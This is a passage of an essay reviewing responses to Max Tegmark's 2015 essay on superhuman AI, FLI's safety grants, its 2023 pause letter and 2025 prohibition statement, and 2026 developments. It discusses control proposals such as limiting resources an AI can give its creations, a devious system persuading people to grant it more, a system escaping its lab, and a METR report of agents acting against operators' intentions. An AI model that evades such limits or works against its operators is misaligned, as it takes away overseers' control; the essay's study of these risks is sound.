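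Pinker and Tegmark agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that superhuman AI is possible in principle, that it would not be malevolent by nature, and that experts' predictions of when it will arrive are unreliable. Pinker even writes that "we have a long time to plan for this". But he assumes engineers will plan as they go along, whereas Tegmark thinks someone has to organise the planning.

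The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people overestimate AI because they confuse performance with competence. When a machine does a task well, they assume it knows everything a person would need to know to do the same. Chess programs beat the best human players but cannot explain why a move is good, and do not know that they are playing a game. By 2014, a deep-learning program, built from many layers of artificial neurons, could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. But the same program might find a baby in a collage of baby parts, and it could not tell a robot where to hold a bottle for the baby. Brooks compares fearing runaway AI because of such results to seeing a more efficient petrol engine and concluding that warp drives are coming soon.

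This is a good reason not to infer too much from a single success. But Brooks goes further and calls the fears "not even remotely well grounded", although he also says nobody knows how hard the remaining work is or how long it will take. He recalls that many researchers once wrongly saw no future in backpropagation, the method from which deep learning grew.

Norvig questions how much intelligence can achieve. He once spent an hour reading and thinking about conflict in the Middle East without finding a solution, and he is fairly sure that a machine thinking a thousand times faster would not have found one either. He adds that no amount of intelligence can solve some problems, because they need more computing power than anyone will ever have. These limits are real, but they do not show that people would be safe from superhuman AI, because overpowering people might be much easier than bringing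 peace to the Middle East.

Norvig was most worried about unemployment and inequality, but he also signed the open letter. He grants that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely and reliably, but says the same is true of large, complex systems without AI. He says people often specify the wrong goals for both. His example is the United States Constitution, whose framers made an error that the country corrected with the amendment abolishing slavery, after more than 600,000 people had died. Someone who holds this view can support research on robust AI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

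### What should people do about it?

Tegmark calls for research across many fields but leaves the details to the open letter and its attachment. Tallinn writes that when recombinant DNA, synthetic viruses and nanotechnology raised fears of catastrophe, sober analysis usually prevailed and led to treaties and protocols. He wants at least as much care with AI, which he calls a "meta-technology" because it can develop further technologies, and this makes its effects harder to analyse. He does not say what an AI treaty would contain. Like Pinker, he appeals to common sense, but his example is nuclear scientists who moved from making fusion more powerful to studying how to contain it, which took a research programme as well as careful engineering.

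Dietterich proposes a specific control. He argues that an intelligence explosion will not happen by accident, because a system would have to do four things repeatedly:

1. carry out experiments, to learn what people do not already know;
2. discover shortcuts through problems that would otherwise take too much computation;
3. design new hardware and algorithms that use those shortcuts;
4. give its new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can do the same.

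He thinks only the last step is dangerous. He considers regulating the third but thinks the rules would be hard to enforce, so he would limit the resources that a system can give to the devices it designs. He answers the objection that a devious system could talk people into giving it more resources by saying that this makes great science fiction, and that engineers set such limits every day when they test new devices.

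A company or an army in one of Omohundro's arms races may find it easy to set a limit, but it will find the limit harder to keep, and Dietterich does not say who would enforce it. Omohundro would rather secure the AI's surroundings. He notes that even a quantum computer the size of the universe could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the Big Bang, so people can build defences that no AI could break. But he calls existing computer infrastructure "woefully inadequate" for this.

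Yudkowsky thinks the central task is to build a superhuman AI that wants good outcomes, which Bostrom calls the "value loading problem". In his example, researchers train a system by showing it happy, smiling people and labelling them as valuable. While the system is weak, it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. When it becomes powerful enough, it fills the universe with molecular smiley faces. If AI can fail like this, Pinker's "feedback from incremental implementations" would give no warning.

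Yudkowsky also acknowledges that starting early is difficult, because the AI systems of 2015 were too weak to show most of these problems and so could not be used to test solutions. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, still wants work to start early, partly for its results and partly to recruit able people who will be in place when the nature of the problem becomes clearer. The case for recruiting them holds even if the first research produces no useful results.

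Bostrom mainly wants mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and perhaps philosophers, while Tegmark also wants economists and lawyers. Bostrom is also more cautious about what preparation can achieve. Tegmark writes that the outcome "depends on how we prepare for it", while Bostrom thinks it depends mainly on how hard the problem is, and that people's efforts will have "some effect on the odds". He adds that an easy solution may turn up, or that things may go well without special effort.

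Several contributors were more concerned with much simpler machines. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a program that two Swiss artists gave $100 a week to spend on an anonymous online market. It bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. He points out that the law deters crime by punishing people afterwards, and that nobody knows how to punish a machine. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, warns that AI can already deduce private facts from people's online behaviour. On average, four Facebook "likes" were enough to tell whether someone was gay.

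The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan worry about programs that nobody understands. A program may be very good at judging loan applications, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from it what to change next year, and its owners cannot know whether a version that works in Britain will work in Brazil. They accept that we may eventually need to worry about all-powerful machines, but say that "first we need to worry about putting machines in charge" of decisions they are not intelligent enough to make.

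These concerns do not conflict with the research priorities paper, which covers liability, security and control for existing systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, however, thought that alarm about superhuman AI distracted people from the more pressing danger of giving clueless machines too much authority. He has a point if the two problems compete for the same attention and money, but some research would serve both. For example, a method for finding out why a program refused a loan might also help people identify a more powerful system's goals.

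Gregory Paul, an independent researcher who writes about dinosaurs, sees no reason why *Homo sapiens* deserves special protection, particularly if its successors can think consciously. He also considers the discussion useless, because if the technology never works there is nothing to worry about, and if it does, people will build superhuman minds whatever the law says.

His second claim is more serious for Tegmark because it means that preparing would change nothing. But even if someone is bound to build such a machine, it still matters which machine they build. Yudkowsky's reason for caring about this does not depend on loyalty to humans. He does not want silicon minds to serve carbon ones for ever, but he would rather the future held many strange and happy minds than paper clips, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that.

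Tegmark offers less theory than many of these contributors. Unlike him, Omohundro and Russell explain why a machine's goals might clash with people's, and Aguirre gives reasons for his probabilities. Tegmark's answer stands out because it reports an organised effort and asks for action. Others mention that effort only in passing. Tallinn praises FLI for bringing leading AI researchers together, Yudkowsky calls its research priorities a step in the right direction, and Bostrom looks forward to the first large meeting on a technical agenda for AI safety. Aguirre does not mention FLI at all. Tegmark describes his institute's work before he makes any argument about machines, and he urges readers to look at the open letter.

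## What became of the call to prepare?

Musk answered the call for research with a $10 million gift ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical research on AI, and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

The conference and the open letter deserve some of the credit. Musk, who had taken part in the conference, explained his gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, FLI's announcement of the grants, Kumar (2015) wrote that this agreement among researchers had moved Musk to give. Staff of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also attended and thought the conference had led many prominent newcomers to take AI safety more seriously.

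There is no evidence that Tegmark's essay had such an influence. Musk announced his gift a day before a newspaper first published a selection of the Edge answers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the grants and the open letters as the year's main results.

### What the grants paid for

On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that it had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Musk's gift supplied $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). FLI kept Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a slightly lower grant total of $6.5 million.

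The average grant was about $190,000. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310, which helped pay one part-time researcher. Even these sums mattered because the field was so small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each. Spread over three years, the grants came to slightly more per year than the two budgets combined.

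The subjects follow the research priorities paper closely. Three teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching them. Others studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, how to keep weapons under human control, and how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Dietterich's team wanted AI systems to notice situations their designers had not foreseen.

FLI also funded research on which safety work is worth doing early, a question Tegmark's essay skips. One project set out to compare work aimed at an early arrival of superhuman AI with work aimed at a later one. Its proposers pointed out that if superhuman AI is far off, more people can join the work later, but work for an early arrival "has to happen now if it is to happen at all".

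Some grantees disagreed about method. One team wanted to build simple models and mathematical foundations for controlling powerful AI, and compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903, which came long before anyone could reach space. Researchers at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA thought that proofs about self-improving machines depended on unrealistic assumptions. They proposed letting a machine change itself in small, reversible steps and testing each change against experience. Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety because it was too early to know which approach would matter.

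Open Philanthropy also thought the biggest risk was that the research would contribute nothing useful, and it noticed that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the projects. Reviewers had favoured proposals under $100,000, which may have helped to discourage strong applicants from leading institutions. The shortage of deep learning projects became more serious when companies used deep learning to build the leading AI systems of the 2020s.

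One of the grantees was Paul Christiano, who became a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, now a standard way to make language models follow instructions. This supports Bostrom's argument that early work is partly a way of recruiting able people, though it does not show that the grant led to the method.

### The eight objections become myths

The Future of Life Institute turned Tegmark's list of objections into a web page, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The page has no date, but it links to talks from a 2017 conference. It includes seven of the eight objections, often with the same examples, including the quarks, the tigers, the anthill and the laughter in Puerto Rico.

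In the essay, Tegmark uses an argument about goals to answer critics who say that AI is not malevolent by nature. On the web page, FLI now uses the same argument to correct people who fear that machines will turn evil.

FLI no longer lists the objection "Humans deserve to be replaced" as a mistake. Instead, it counts the question of whether machines will replace people, coexist with them or merge with them among the "interesting controversies". This is fairer to people such as Sutton.

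FLI added several myths to the list. One is that the danger depends on whether machines are conscious, but a driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Another is that people know superhuman AI will arrive this century, so the list now covers mistakes made by believers as well as sceptics.

FLI once called it a myth that people who worry about superhuman AI think it is only a few years away. It said most of them expected it to take decades. That correction is now out of date. In its press release for a 2025 statement on superintelligence, FLI said that leading experts believed such systems were less than ten years away.

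### From research to prohibition

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not want to slow AI down. Tegmark described a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and in an interview quoted by Carrier Management (2015), he called the grants the first investment in wisdom. FLI wrote on its page about the benefits and risks of AI that the best way to win this race was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter".

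The Future of Life Institute gave up that position on 22 March 2023, when it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that now has 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. Other AI development could continue.

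The 2023 request was limited, but it shifted the burden of proof to developers. The 2015 signatories wanted safety research to accompany progress in AI, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The 2023 letter ended with a warning not to "rush unprepared into a fall", close to the wording of Tegmark's essay.

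Tegmark gave his reasons in a podcast recorded a few hours before FLI published the letter. He had come to expect human-level AI much sooner than most safety researchers did, partly because models trained only to predict the next word had developed surprisingly general abilities. Safety research was not keeping up, so he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes.

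This is a change of strategy, but it follows from his 2015 argument. If safety research takes 30 years from 2015 but superhuman AI now looks likely by 2035, the research won't be finished in time unless people speed it up or delay the AI.

The laboratories did not carry out the pause that the letter's signatories had asked for. The Decoder reported later in 2023 that Tegmark blamed competition between companies, which he called "a race to the bottom". He still considered the letter a success because it had made concern about AI mainstream.

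In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the pause FLI called for in 2023, the prohibition would have no end date. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who all signed the 2015 letter, also signed this statement. The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, while FLI's list of its open letters shows 134,015 for it.

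FLI published a poll with the statement. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's website now dates to March 2026, quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that figure. It found that 5% of respondents supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to a race. But on the question closest to the statement, a clear majority (64%) said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

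The next document, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), covers much more than superintelligence. FLI's copy is headed "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026", and FLI announced the declaration on 4 March. Its 33 principles include the 2025 prohibition almost word for word, off-switches for powerful systems, and a ban on designs that let AI improve itself autonomously. Others concern monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, and criminal penalties for some executives. Brockman had asked in 2015 whether thinking machines would expect civil rights. The signatories say that AI should never have legal personhood and that nobody should design a system that deserves it.

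They also condemn an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, returning to the objection that FLI had dropped from its list of myths. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. One signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in 2015 with his DeepMind co-founders that the slow pace of research would leave time for safety work.

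FLI has changed along with its requests. In 2015 it was an all-volunteer organisation whose main project was a research fund. It now has more than 35 full-time staff. It still makes grants, but it also planned to spend up to $8 million, more than it awarded in the 2015 grants, on an advertising campaign about AI in five American states (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Tegmark, now FLI's chair, wants laws as well as research. In February 2026, during the US Department of War's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models, he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted legislators to write the limits into law.

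In November he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win investors and influence while racing to build AI that improves itself. On 18 November FLI published the same charge under the title *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review applications for the 2015 grants. Dietterich, who received one of those grants, also signed the statement, as did Pinker. Pinker may have signed without coming to fear superhuman AI, because a sceptic could also object to a company's safety claims.

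Politicians have taken up the idea of a ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist. It has not become law. Amodei has proposed a milder law to slow advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), but critics say it would still allow dangerous progress.

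### The case against slowing down

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the thinking behind a ban. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions adapt slowly no matter how fast the laboratories advance. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as monitoring and auditing. They also oppose restricting who may develop AI, because they believe this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few hands. They would rather make society better able to withstand whatever goes wrong.

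Russell has partly answered the charge that a prohibition is drastic. He described the 2025 statement as only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But as long as scientists do not agree on how to make superintelligence safe, the demand has the effect of a ban.

A better reply is that slow adoption protects people only from harm that requires wide use. A system could escape its developers' control inside a laboratory, before any ordinary company has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because the 2025 statement does not say who would check that nobody was building superintelligence, or how.

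AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists another argument people make against a slowdown. Safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, when researchers can study something similar. If so, the best plan might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. This argument counts against both Tegmark's case for starting early and the 2023 pause. But the plan works only if developers recognise the right moment and all of them stop, and none of them stopped in 2023.

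### The 2015 predictions in late 2026

Nobody can yet score the median forecast from Puerto Rico, which gave even odds of human-level AI by 2045. But AI has mostly advanced faster than recent forecasts predicted. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

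This counts against the Edge contributors who thought preparation was premature, and against Pinker's view that progress was slow. Pinker had also doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose AI, because he thought it would not be profitable. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell general-purpose models, had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. In 2015, Aguirre gave general-purpose AI only a 10% chance of arriving within thirty years. He is now FLI's chief executive and campaigns against a race to build it.

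Tegmark's claim that machines can have goals that clash with people's also looks stronger. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents at OpenAI had acted against their operators' intentions. This behavior rebuts the objection "Machines don't have goals" in Tegmark's sense of "goals". It does not show that such systems have the broad, lasting goals that would make a superhuman AI most dangerous.

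The record on preparation is worse. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from goals that conflict with people's. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Tegmark had wanted researchers to solve the safety problems before machines became powerful enough for failures to be catastrophic. If METR is right, more than eleven years later safety still depended mainly on the models' limited abilities, and that protection shrinks as the models improve.
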